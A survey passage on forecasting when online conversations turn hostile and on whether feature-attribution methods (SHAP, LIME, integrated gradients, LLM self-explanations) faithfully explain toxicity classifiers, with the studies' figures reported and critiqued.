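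A limit counted in messages also means something different on Wikipedia, where a message averages 58 words and most conversations involve two to four people. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, shortened Wikipedia conversations from the other end, by hiding the later messages. They fine-tuned two openly available language models, BART and the larger Mistral 7B, to predict whether a conversation would derail. They also tried having Mistral write five possible continuations of each conversation and taking the majority verdict across them.

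| Messages available to the model | BART | Mistral | Mistral with continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2 | 55.6% | 56.0% | 54.5% |
| First 4 | 64.1% | 61.9% | 62.5% |
| All but the last | 65.4% | 64.5% | 71.4% |

With the last message included, BART's accuracy was 95.5%, because it then only had to detect an attack that was already there.

Most of BART's gain came from the third and fourth messages. The median conversation has six messages, so the first four are most of what precedes the last one. Writing continuations helped a lot when the model had everything up to the last message, but not when it had only the first two. Both results fit the idea that the signal grows as the attack approaches, but they also fit the simpler idea that more text helps, because the longer histories here always include later messages.

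The original Wikipedia study reached 61.6% accuracy with only the two opening comments, but its task was to choose between paired conversations, which is easier than judging each one separately. The dataset has since grown to 4,188 conversations. When extending it, researchers looked for conversations with at least four comments before the attack, so the opening is now further from the attack.

### Does the order of the messages matter?

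In *Trouble on the Horizon*, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), who also extended the dataset, introduced CRAFT, the first model to update its prediction of derailment after every comment. One recurrent network reads the words of each comment and condenses them into a list of numbers. A second network, the context encoder, reads those lists in order and keeps the running summary. There were too few labelled conversations to train the model from scratch, and a version trained that way did no better than guessing. So they first trained the networks to write the next comment in a million unlabelled Wikipedia conversations, then fine-tuned them to predict attacks.

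The researchers tested CRAFT on Wikipedia and on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. On Reddit, a conversation counts as derailed if a moderator removed a comment for being rude or hostile. To measure how much the earlier comments help, the researchers disabled the context encoder, so the model had only the latest comment at each step. In another version, they kept the encoder but shuffled the comments in every training and test conversation.

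| Version of CRAFT | Wikipedia | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 66.5% | 63.4% |
| Comments in random order | 65% | 59.5% |
| Latest comment only | 64.9% | 57.7% |

On Wikipedia, the model given shuffled comments did no better than the one without history, which suggests that the order of the comments accounts for most of the benefit of history. But the whole benefit is 1.6 points on a test set of roughly 840 conversations, or about one standard error. The Reddit gaps are larger and come from more conversations, and even shuffled history seems to have helped there.

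Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil also took conversations that CRAFT had flagged and shuffled only the comments before the one that set off the alert. About a fifth of the alerts disappeared on Wikipedia, and 12% on Reddit. This shows that the model is sensitive to order, but it may not show how sensitive. An alert goes off the first time a score crosses the threshold, so many of these scores must have been only just above it, and any small change could have pushed them back below.

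When CRAFT correctly predicted an attack, its first alert came an average of three comments before the attack on Wikipedia and four on Reddit. In more than half of these cases, moderators would have had at least three hours' notice on Wikipedia and two on Reddit. That is much more useful than three lines' notice in game chat. But the average includes only the attacks that CRAFT caught, and a model that raised an alert after every opening comment would give the longest notice. CRAFT also raised alerts in 44% of the Wikipedia conversations that stayed civil.

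### What a model loses without the history

Later language models seem at first to need the history even less. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on 19,578 ChangeMyView conversations. The most accurate, at 71.0%, was Gemma2 9B, an open Google model that is small by late-2026 standards. When the researchers gave it only the latest comment at each step, its accuracy fell by 2.3 points, to 68.7%. DeBERTaV3, the best of the older type of language model in the comparison, lost one point.

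The scoring rule hides much of the damage from reading comments one at a time. It counts a conversation as predicted to derail if the model raises an alert after any comment, even if the model would withdraw the alert after the next one. A model with no memory of earlier comments is therefore still scored on the most alarming comment in the whole conversation.

Tran and colleagues introduced a measure called forecast recovery to expose this. They count the conversations in which a model raises an alert but no longer predicts derailment by the end. This reversal is correct if the conversation stays civil and mistaken if it derails. Forecast recovery is the percentage of all test conversations with a correct reversal minus the percentage with a mistaken one.

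The researchers prove that this number equals the accuracy of the model's final prediction minus its accuracy under the any-alert rule. Adding the published accuracy and recovery figures therefore gives the accuracy of the final prediction alone, in the last column:

| Model and input | Accuracy (any alert) | Correct changes | Mistaken changes | Recovery | Accuracy (final prediction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
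| Gemma2, full history | 71.0% | 8.4% | 6.6% | +1.8 | 72.8% |
| Gemma2, latest comment | 68.7% | 10.0% | 14.7% | −4.7 | 64.0% |
| DeBERTaV3, full history | 68.9% | 7.6% | 6.5% | +1.1 | 70.0% |
| DeBERTaV3, latest comment | 67.9% | 13.4% | 16.9% | −3.5 | 64.4% |

Hiding the history lowers Gemma2's score by 8.8 points when it is judged by its final prediction, almost four times the drop in the usual accuracy figure. Without the earlier comments, the model tends to withdraw its alert as soon as somebody writes a calm comment, even if the quarrel is far from over. Removing the history can therefore make it look nearly worthless or quite important, depending on how the analyst turns a series of predictions into one verdict.

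### Waiting for the next reply

People are better than these models at telling when tension will pass. In *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026), nine volunteers played a game with 84 ChangeMyView conversations. They revealed one comment at a time and tried to raise an alert before an attack appeared, without raising one in conversations that stayed civil. In the second round, they were about as accurate as Gemma2 but raised false alerts in 15.6% of the civil conversations, compared with 36.2% for the model. However, they caught only 55.6% of the attacks.

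Gemma2's estimate of the risk fell with the next comment after 61% of its own alerts, but after only 24% of the players' alerts. Greater caution alone doesn't explain this difference, because the players raised alerts at a lower average estimate than the model did (0.61 versus 0.72).

The 61% figure probably makes the model look worse than it is. Kim and colleagues measured tension by the model's own estimate, and an estimate that has just crossed a threshold often falls slightly afterward, whatever people write. They also excluded cases in which the next comment was the attack itself, where waiting would have been a mistake. But the human figure comes from the same conversations and estimates, so the gap between the two figures is harder to dismiss.

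The researchers then added a step that can delay an alert. Whenever the forecasting model's estimate crosses the threshold, a language model writes ten possible replies, and the forecasting model rescores the conversation with each one. If at least eight of the ten bring the estimate back below the threshold, the system holds the alert until the real reply arrives.

| Method | Accuracy | False alerts | Attacks caught |
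|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 | 70.9% | 34.3% | 76.1% |
| Gemma2, waiting when replies look calm | 70.9% | 26.7% | 68.4% |
| Gemma2, waiting at random | 69.4% | 30.2% | 69.0% |
| Gemma2 with a stricter threshold | 70.0% | 26.7% | 66.8% |

False alerts fall by more than a fifth at equal accuracy, but the system also misses more attacks. Without any simulation, a stricter threshold reaches the same rate of false alerts and catches 1.6 points fewer attacks than the system with simulated replies, although the researchers had to pick that threshold using the test data, which a platform couldn't do. The simulated replies therefore add a modest improvement.

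The wording of the replies is perhaps more interesting for ranking features. After an alert that the system upheld, replies were more likely to contain phrases such as "people like you", "you sound like" and "why don't you". After an alert that it held back, they were more likely to contain "would argue that", "even if you" or "would you say". Second-person accusations and softened disagreement also separated the Wikipedia conversations that derailed from those that didn't. Here they distinguish replies to a tense comment, which suggests that softening a disagreement may matter most right after such a comment. Measuring a feature's position from the start or end of the conversation would not reveal this.

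### How the data can produce a recency effect

A model may rely on the latest messages because of how researchers trained it. CRAFT and the models in the 2025 benchmark learned from one snapshot of each conversation, with every comment except the last. In a conversation that derails, that last comment is the attack. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021) pointed out in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment* that this teaches a model to predict whether the next comment will be an attack. In use, the model has to predict whether any later comment will be one.

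Kim and colleagues argue that such training biases models towards immediate tension. Tran and colleagues found a sign of this when they tuned a threshold for each of 30 trained models. Of these thresholds, 28 were above 0.5, with an average of 0.65. They suggest that the thresholds are high because the models overestimate the risk at tense moments in the middle of a conversation, having seen too few examples of such moments ending well.

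Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard trained BERT on several snapshots of each conversation, taken at its last few turns, with less weight on the earlier snapshots. On Wikipedia, the share of its warnings that came only at the last moment fell from 17.5% to 7.5%, while F1 fell slightly. On Reddit, F1 fell by almost seven points. How early a model warns therefore depends at least partly on how it is trained. The game-chat models were trained only to predict the next message, and three messages of history may be enough for that task but too few for a longer forecast.

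The choice of conversations can have a similar effect. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard ran a toxicity classifier over both datasets and found toxic language before the last comment in 31.9% of the Reddit conversations but only 0.1% of the Wikipedia ones. The Wikipedia figure is so low because of that dataset's civility filter, which also removes every conversation in which somebody was openly rude and the others calmed things down. An insult in the third of eight comments can't rank highly as a feature if the dataset contains no such conversations. A model trained on the remaining conversations also has few examples of tension that rises and then fades, so it is likely to treat a sharp remark as a sign of an imminent attack.

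Without such a filter, the latest comments can rank highly because they are already part of a fight, which may explain some of the pattern in the game chats.

A feature's position can also matter because models limit the length of their input. The older language models in the benchmark accept at most 512 tokens, so Tran and colleagues removed the beginning of longer conversations. In a long argument, the opening comments then have no importance because the model never receives them.

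### Warning signs in the first ten replies

Some outcomes can be predicted from much earlier in a conversation, especially with features other than words. For *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, Saveski, Roy and Roy (2021) collected 1.18 million conversations that began with tweets by or mentioning news outlets and candidates in the 2018 US midterm elections. They tried to predict how toxic the rest of a conversation would be from its first ten replies. Their features described who had replied to whom, who followed whom, how many friends the participants had in common and how quickly the replies arrived.

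Conversations that start toxic tend to stay toxic, which would make predicting later toxicity too easy. The researchers therefore compared each conversation only with others that had the same number of toxic tweets among the first ten replies, and predicted whether the rest would be more or less toxic than the median for that group. Random guessing would be right half the time. The structural features alone were right 61.6% of the time for the news conversations and 59.9% for the election ones, and adding toxicity scores for the early tweets improved the results. Half of the news conversations reached ten replies within five minutes, so a prediction could come very early.

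This result is compatible with the game-chat result because the two studies predict different things. Whether the next message will need a moderator may depend on what somebody has just said, while the average tone of the next hundred replies may depend more on whether the participants know each other. Saveski and colleagues found that toxic replies came more often from people with no social connection to the person they were answering, and this lack of connection can be apparent from the first reply.

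Their study also shows that a test of history length can be misleading. Accuracy fell as the model received more of the conversation, particularly for the news tweets, but this doesn't show that the later replies were useless, because the dataset and the prediction task changed too. To have enough left to predict, the researchers kept only conversations at least twice as long as the opening they used, so the news dataset shrank from 149,000 conversations for ten-reply openings to 36,000 for hundred-reply openings. The prediction also became harder because longer openings produced finer groups of similar conversations. A fair comparison would keep the conversations and the outcome fixed and change only the amount of history, as the game-chat experiment did.

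In *Forecasting “Neg Storms”*, Akter, Singh and Atrey also used the first ten comments, this time on Instagram and Reddit, to try to predict "neg storms", sudden bursts of toxic comments later in a thread. A model using only the timing features had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.70 for one using only the content of the comments and 0.797 for one using both.

Part of the advantage of timing features probably comes from how the storms and the features are defined. Akter and colleagues measure a storm by the number of toxic comments per second, so a thread that moves quickly from the start is more likely to reach a high rate later. Some of their timing features, such as the gaps between toxic comments, also depend on which comments are toxic. The best result comes from a test set of only about 220 threads. Even so, the first ten comments contain information about what happens much later, and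 a model limited to lists of positive and negative words would miss a lot of it.

### Does context change what people call toxic?

In detection, earlier messages serve only as context for the one being judged, but people sometimes need that context. "Great argument!" is a compliment by itself, but it's probably sarcastic after a comment that calls someone "inherently stupid". *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) gives this example from Wikipedia and measures how often such cases occur. One group of crowdworkers judged 250 randomly chosen comments without context, and another group judged the same comments with the discussion's title and the previous comment.

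The verdict changed for 13 of the 250 comments, or 5.2%. Nine became toxic with context and four became non-toxic. The percentage is low because most comments are harmless with or without context. Only 20 were judged toxic by at least one group, and the groups agreed on just seven of those. Some of the disagreement must be ordinary variation between people, since only three workers from each group judged each comment. The study had no second group without context, so it's unclear how much.

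Pavlopoulos and colleagues then had workers label 20,000 more comments, half of them with context, and trained a range of classifiers with and without access to the previous comment. They found no evidence that context improved the classifiers, probably because it mattered for too few comments. Only 151 of the 10,000 comments labelled with context were toxic, and context would have changed the verdict for only some of those.

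Follow-up work has examined the small effect more closely. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) argues that context is needed to detect covert toxicity, which doesn't show in the words themselves, and notes that earlier studies mostly counted how many labels changed and in which direction. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) reports that very few researchers had worked on context-aware detection at that point.

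More context doesn't necessarily help the workers who label the data. In early trials, Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed workers all the earlier comments in a discussion, and the workers tended to ignore them. The researchers had to cut the context to one earlier comment and ask whether it was more or less toxic than the one being judged, to make sure that workers read it.

The labels limit what any test of position can find in a detection model. In seven of the ten public datasets that Pavlopoulos and colleagues reviewed, the people labelling the comments saw no context. A classifier trained on such labels can gain almost nothing from the rest of the conversation. An analyst who removed the earlier messages from its input would find they had no importance, even if a moderator reading the whole thread would judge some comments differently.

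## Do the rankings describe what the model does?

A ranking is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and plausible if it looks convincing to people. For example, a classifier trained on a forum where nearly every abusive message mentioned another user by name might give "@sam you are an idiot" a toxicity score of 0.90. Most moderators would expect "idiot" to be the main reason for the score, so a ranking that puts "idiot" first is plausible. But deleting "idiot" lowers the score only to 0.84, while deleting "@sam" lowers it to 0.30. A faithful ranking therefore puts "@sam" first, though a moderator might think that was an error.

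A test meant to measure faithfulness can easily measure plausibility instead. HateXplain, a 2021 dataset of social media posts, includes the words that annotators marked as the reasons for their labels. Comparing a method's top words with the annotators' words measures the method's agreement with people, regardless of what the classifier did. Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) warn in *QUACKIE* that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because it creates unwarranted trust in the prediction.

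They also point out that a classifier's reasons for a wrong verdict shouldn't match a person's reasons for the right one, so a fair comparison must exclude the classifier's mistakes. On hate speech, that removes a lot of data. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024) tested eight public toxicity classifiers on texts from HateXplain, and the best was right 67.8% of the time. Different classifiers also make different mistakes, so each would have its own test set.

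### Deleting the top words, or keeping only those

The usual tests of faithfulness need no human labels. One deletes the words that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the score falls, which researchers call comprehensiveness. The other, sufficiency, keeps only those words and measures how much of the score is lost. A faithful explanation should have a large loss in the first test and a small one in the second. These are invented results for the forum classifier:

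| Word ranked first | Score without it | Loss | Score with only that word | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot" | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| "@sam" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Here both tests favour "@sam", but they can conflict. In the earlier example of a message with both "stupid" and "idiot", either word alone scores 0.90 and the two together score 0.95. An explanation that names only "idiot" does badly in the deletion test, because removing "idiot" leaves "stupid" and lowers the score by only 0.05. It does very well in the other test, because keeping only "idiot" also lowers the score by only 0.05. The explanation correctly identifies one word that is enough for a high score but omits the other.

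Deleting ten words usually lowers a toxic message's score more than deleting two, so a comparison is fair only if every method selects the same number of words. A random selection of that size makes a useful baseline. Both tests also make the classifier score broken sentences, and this problem is likely to be worse when only the top words remain, since most of the message is gone.

Rychener and colleagues also avoided human labels, by choosing a task in which the important sentence is known in advance. A classifier receives a question and a passage, and predicts whether the passage contains the answer. If it does, the sentence with the answer should matter most, because the question can't be answered without it. They confirmed that removing this sentence lowered the classifiers' confidence much more than removing the rest of the passage.

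Toxicity has no equivalent, because an abusive comment may have several abusive sentences. Even when it has only one, the classifier's score may depend on something else, as the forum classifier's does.

### Planting a known shortcut

An analyst can check a ranking method against a known answer by tampering with the training data, for example by adding a meaningless word such as "zorp" to some of the toxic messages and none of the harmless ones. If the classifier then gives "thanks for the help zorp" a high score, it has learned the shortcut, and a faithful method should rank "zorp" first in that message. Ribeiro and colleagues' test of LIME was similar in that they knew which words their decision trees used.

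Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, ran a test of this kind on classifiers that take both an image and a text. In one dataset, a small mark in the corner of 2% of the images indicated the correct label. In another, of medical images and reports, a hospital's marker appeared in 6% of cases, all labelled "abnormal". Their method searches for edits to the image and text that change the prediction. It then restores the original image and text separately to see how much each contributes, and flags cases where the balance is unusual for that classifier.

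The method separated predictions that relied on the shortcut from the others almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.987 on the first dataset and 1.000 on the second. It also located the marks well. The overlap between the true mark and the region it picked out was 97% of their combined area on the first dataset and 84% on the second.

These shortcuts stood out because they were rare. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that a common shortcut may look typical. The forum classifier's reliance on "@sam" would be hard to detect this way, because nearly every message it flags would show the same pattern. A planted word or mark is also simpler than most of what a classifier learns, so failing to find one is a serious flaw in a method, but a method that finds it may still miss a subtler shortcut.

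### How often do methods disagree?

Most analysts have no planted shortcut to check against, so they compare several methods and hope they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed.

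The interviewees cared about which features came out on top, their order and their direction, and hardly at all about the exact values. The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. To see how they differ, imagine that two methods rank the words of "@sam you are an idiot" like this, with a plus for words that raise the score and a minus for words that lower it:

| Position | Method A | Method B |
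|---|---|---|
| 1 | idiot (+) | idiot (+) |
| 2 | you (+) | you (−) |
| 3 | @sam (+) | are (+) |
| 4 | are (+) | an (+) |
| 5 | an (+) | @sam (+) |

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top four words that both methods have | 0.75 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both have in the same position | 0.50 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both have with the same sign | 0.50 |
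| Signed rank agreement | Share that both have in the same position with the same sign | 0.25 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two orders, for all five words | 0.70 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of word pairs that both put in the same order | 0.80 |

An analyst could describe these two methods as agreeing 80% of the time or 25% of the time. Both rank "idiot" first, although "@sam" has by far the larger effect on this classifier's score, so even perfect agreement would not have made them faithful. Disagreement also does not prove that one method is wrong. Deleting "pretty" from "pretty useless" lowered the score by twice the word's Shapley value, but both numbers were correct because they measure different things.

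Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients. For text, they used a neural network that sorts news sentences by topic, and looked at the top 11 words, a quarter of the average sentence. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so on average a pair put at most about one of the 11 words in the same position. Two closely related gradient methods had a feature agreement of 0.61. LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were between 0.4 and 0.6, while Kernel SHAP's were between 0.2 and 0.4.

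Rank agreement is a strict measure. If two methods give the same order except that one has an extra word at the top, ten of the eleven words match but none is in the same position, so rank agreement is zero. Two random orders of 44 words would have a rank agreement of about 0.02, so the methods probably did only slightly better than chance. The correlations suggest that the methods broadly agreed on which words mattered more, but disagreed on the details that a moderator would see in a short list of top words.

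Agreement between methods also depends on the size of the units being ranked. For images divided into large patches, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95. For single pixels, two of the gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001. Words are somewhere in between, and methods may agree more on a four-word chat message than on a news sentence. They should agree even more on a message with one obvious insult, if the classifier relies on that insult.

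Some practitioners think the problem is exaggerated. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, an essay from a machine learning newsletter, reports that permutation importance, SHAP and plots of feature effects usually give a coherent picture of a model, though the author calls its examples anecdotal. Both this essay and Krishna and colleagues could easily be right, because the essay's examples concern a model's overall behaviour, while Krishna and colleagues compared explanations of single predictions, where no averaging smooths out the differences.

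Another response is to train the classifier so that the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as a setting that developers can adjust during training. This would spare a platform from publishing two conflicting explanations of the same removal. But methods can agree without being faithful to the classifier, like the two that both missed "@sam". The explanations would also describe the retrained classifier, which may behave differently from the original.

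### What SHAP and integrated gradients can't tell

Some failures occur however carefully an analyst applies the method. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and their supporters usually count these as advantages.

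Two invented classifiers illustrate the difficulty. Each scores a message by a single feature, the strength of its most negative word, and the analyst uses a strength of 0 as the baseline.

| Strength of the most negative word | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 (the message) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Completeness requires the attribution to be 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 for both classifiers. Yet softening the word slightly, to 0.4, lowers the score with classifier A and raises it with classifier B. The attribution compares the message with a distant baseline, so it can't show what a small change would do.

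The theorem extends this to any number of features. Say a user wants to decide from the attribution whether softening a word would help. Sensitivity is the probability that the user decides correctly when softening would help, and specificity is the probability that the user decides correctly when it wouldn't. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, a total of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no rule based only on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a total above 1 across all the models a user might face.

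The result rests on two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its present value, and the baseline must include values farther away. Second, the family of possible models must be flexible enough that a model can behave in any way near the message and still be adjusted elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and these methods give the right answer for linear models. The blog post *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023) describes a general pattern in which the guarantees hold in simple settings where people hardly need an explanation.

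Trained networks might behave better than the worst case that a guarantee covers, so the researchers also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets of tables or images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the effect with the one predicted from the attribution. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing, both on whether to raise or lower a feature and on whether the output responded to it at all. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

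For toxicity, the theorem fits a sentiment score much better than it fits single words. A feature such as "contains 'you'" has only two values, so it can't change by a small amount. The researchers expect the proof to carry over to features with more than a few distinct values, which could include a position in a sentence that thousands of words might fill. But a similar gap appears with words that are either present or absent. "Stupid" and "idiot" each had a large Shapley value, although deleting either one barely lowered the score.

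Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then testing it directly on the model. To find out whether a gentler word would keep a message from being removed, an analyst can try twenty gentler words and score each version. This takes more queries than reading an existing attribution and answers only that question, but it doesn't depend on a baseline.

### Can an irrelevant feature outrank the one that decides?

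A second criticism applies specifically to Shapley values, even exact ones. It starts from a strict definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the model's output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

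*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a larger value. Its examples were small functions found by brute force. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) then proved that yes/no functions that produce such faults exist for any number of features above two or three. For simplicity, they assumed that every combination of feature values is equally likely.

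Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two features. Rescaled to toxicity scores, it could describe a classifier that can't judge quoted text and gives every message with a quotation the same score:

| | Contains "you" | No "you" |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a quotation | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| No quotation | 0.90 | 0.10 |

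The message being explained has both features and scores 0.70. The quotation alone guarantees that score, so "you" is irrelevant. If all four kinds of message are equally common, the average score is 0.60. Adding the quotation first raises the expected score from 0.60 to 0.70. If "you" is added first, the expected score rises to 0.80, and adding the quotation then lowers it to 0.70. These two effects cancel, so the quotation has a Shapley value of zero even though it determines the score. "You" adds 0.20 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.10.

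One could reply that the two ideas of importance measure different things. Shapley values divide up the difference between 0.70 and the average of 0.60, and "you" does help to explain why the message scores above average. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a good answer to this by showing that if an edit changes the output by altering as few features as possible, none of those features is irrelevant. In the example, removing the quotation changes the score, but removing "you" does not.

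However, removing the quotation raises the score to 0.90, which doesn't help the person who posted the message. Relevance also depends on whether the output is the exact score or the decision to take the message down. If the platform takes down everything above 0.5, "you" and the quotation are each enough to have the message taken down, so both are relevant to the decision. The message's author would have to remove both to get it restored, even if one of them is irrelevant to the exact score.

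The criticism therefore applies most strongly to reading a Shapley value of zero as "this feature doesn't matter". It is less clear how often trained toxicity classifiers behave like the examples. The proofs show that such functions exist and are easy to construct, but not that training tends to produce them. The equal-likelihood assumption is also unrealistic for text, where an insult and a very negative word usually occur together.

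### Proposed repairs

The critics want to keep Shapley values but change how they value each set of features. According to *The Explanation Game* (2025), the problem is the usual practice of valuing a set by the model's average output when those features are fixed. The corrected version gives a set a value of 1 if fixing its features guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise. With this change, the quotation in the example gets a Shapley value of 1 and "you" gets 0. If the output is instead the removal decision at a threshold of 0.5, each gets 0.5.

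Nobody can check a guarantee on every possible message, so for complex models the researchers' software, nuSHAP, checks it only on a sample. That weakens the guarantee considerably for text, because a message outside the sample might break it. The corrected values also ignore the size of an effect. Unless the analyst sets a tolerance, a word that moves the score from 0.70 to 0.71 breaks the guarantee as much as one that moves it from 0.70 to 0.10.

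Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from nuSHAP and ordinary SHAP, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to higher positions. The average overlap was 0.84 on a small flower dataset, 0.41 on a dataset of spam and other emails, and 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that researchers should reassess the most important findings based on SHAP. The low figures show that the choice of definition can change a ranking completely, but they count as errors in SHAP only if one accepts the strict definition of relevance.

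A smaller fix concerns averaged SHAP values, which analysts often use to decide which features to drop. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a function that depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero at every data point. SHAP combines feature values that never occur together, and they chose the function's outputs for those combinations so that the feature's contributions cancelled out.

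To fix this, they shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values. This reveals where the cancelling happened, although it also creates the same kind of impossible messages that distort permutation importance. They proved that if a feature's SHAP value is zero across all the shuffled combinations, the model's output doesn't depend on that feature for those combinations, so an analyst can safely drop it. Similarly, a small average means a small effect, and this holds even for Kernel SHAP, the approximation that most people use.

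The guarantee covers only features with low values. A high value after shuffling may come entirely from messages that nobody could write. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore offer a safe way to shorten a list of features, but their proof doesn't make the order of the remaining ones any more trustworthy.

### Equally accurate classifiers

A ranking that accurately describes one classifier can be wrong about another that performs just as well. On the forum where abusive messages nearly always contain both a mention and an insult, one training run might produce a classifier that relies on mentions and wrongly flags "@sam thanks for the help". Another run might produce one that relies on insults and wrongly flags "I was an idiot to sell that guitar". If these two kinds of message are equally common, the classifiers are equally accurate even though their rankings are opposites.

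This happens because the training data doesn't determine which of two overlapping features the model uses, so the choice can depend on chance. Gomez and colleagues measured how chance affects the classifications that toxicity models make. They fine-tuned one RoBERTa-based model 40 times on the same data and changed only the random seed, which sets some of the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a leading public classifier. They repeated the experiment with a second model and dataset, and kept 16 of 20 versions.

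| | First model (35 versions) | Second model (16 versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Texts on which at least two versions disagree | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| The same, for HateXplain texts only | 31.9% | 26.6% |
| Average disagreement between two versions | 8.3% | 6.9% |

Gomez and colleagues call the first row "arbitrariness" and compare it to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of cases. The comparison is too strong. A text counts as disputed if even one version dissents, so the share of disputed texts can only grow as researchers train more versions. On those texts, the split was typically about 86% to 14%, or 30 versions against 5. The third row is closer to what a user faces. If a platform retrained its classifier with a new seed, about 8% of its verdicts on the full set of texts would change.

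Even 8% is a large share of decisions to depend on nothing in the message. But the researchers chose datasets that are difficult for classifiers, and the public classifier they used as a benchmark was right only 58% to 68% of the time on three of the four. The share would probably be much lower in an ordinary comment section, where most messages are plainly harmless.

Disagreement varied with the group being attacked. Versions of the first model disagreed on about 35% of texts attacking LGBTQ people and about 30% of those attacking women or men. Versions of the second model disagreed on racist texts more than twice as often as on texts attacking women or men. Versions disagreed more often when human annotators had also disagreed, which suggests that some texts are unclear. However, the versions also disagreed on many texts that all the annotators had labelled the same way.

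The study compared verdicts and did not rank features. However, if two versions have the same baseline but give a message different scores, their complete attributions add up to different totals, so at least one word's attribution must differ. Attributions can also differ when the scores are the same, because the versions may have relied on different words.

A ranking from a single trained classifier therefore can't show whether a feature is important in the data or only in that training run. Fisher and colleagues, who introduced the model reliance ratio, suggest reporting the range of a feature's importance across all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. A researcher who wants to learn about online conflict should first retrain the classifier several times and distrust any feature whose rank changes from run to run.

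### When the model writes its own reasons

Language models such as gpt-oss-safeguard return written reasons with their verdicts. These reasons are usually more plausible than a list of weighted words, because the model can name the rule and describe how the message broke it. But nothing about how the model produces them ensures that they reflect what caused the verdict. They don't even have to meet a constraint like the one on SHAP attributions, which must add up to the score.

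An analyst can still test faithfulness, using edits instead of attributions. If a model removes "@sam you are an idiot" and writes that the message insults another user, the analyst can replace "idiot" with "expert" and ask for a new verdict. If the model still removes the message, the stated reason wasn't needed for the verdict. The analyst should also change something the reason leaves out, such as the name. If the model leaves "you are an idiot" up without "@sam", the original verdict depended on the name, which the stated reason didn't mention. A language model can give different verdicts on the same text, so the analyst has to run each version many times.

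These tests need only the verdicts, so a platform can run them on a model it rents from another company, where integrated gradients would be impossible. In one experiment, Hasić and colleagues used the same kind of access to probe a commercial-style language model through its scores for a fixed set of answers.

An analyst can also check a model's self-knowledge directly by asking it for an edit that would change its verdict, then trying that edit. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found such explanations unreliable. They can also fail by changing too much of the text. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the model kept little of the film review besides "The movie was". Deleting nearly the whole review may well change the verdict, but it doesn't identify which words were responsible. A moderation model that rewrites an entire message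 to make it acceptable has the same problem, even if every such rewrite changes the verdict.

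## Is an important feature the reason a message was acted on?

A ranking of features can describe a classifier accurately without explaining why a moderator removed a message or why a conversation turned hostile. The top feature may be a proxy, which predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with something else that affects it.

Second-person pronouns are a good example. On Wikipedia, Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury found that "you" strongly predicted a coming attack, whether it appeared in the opening comment or in the reply. A reader could take that result to mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence:

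| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model relies on "you" | Scores from the same model before and after an edit that changes only the pronoun |
| "You" predicts moderation | Known moderation decisions on new messages from the platform in question |
| "You" provokes attacks | A comparison in which people's wording changes but nothing else about the conversation does |

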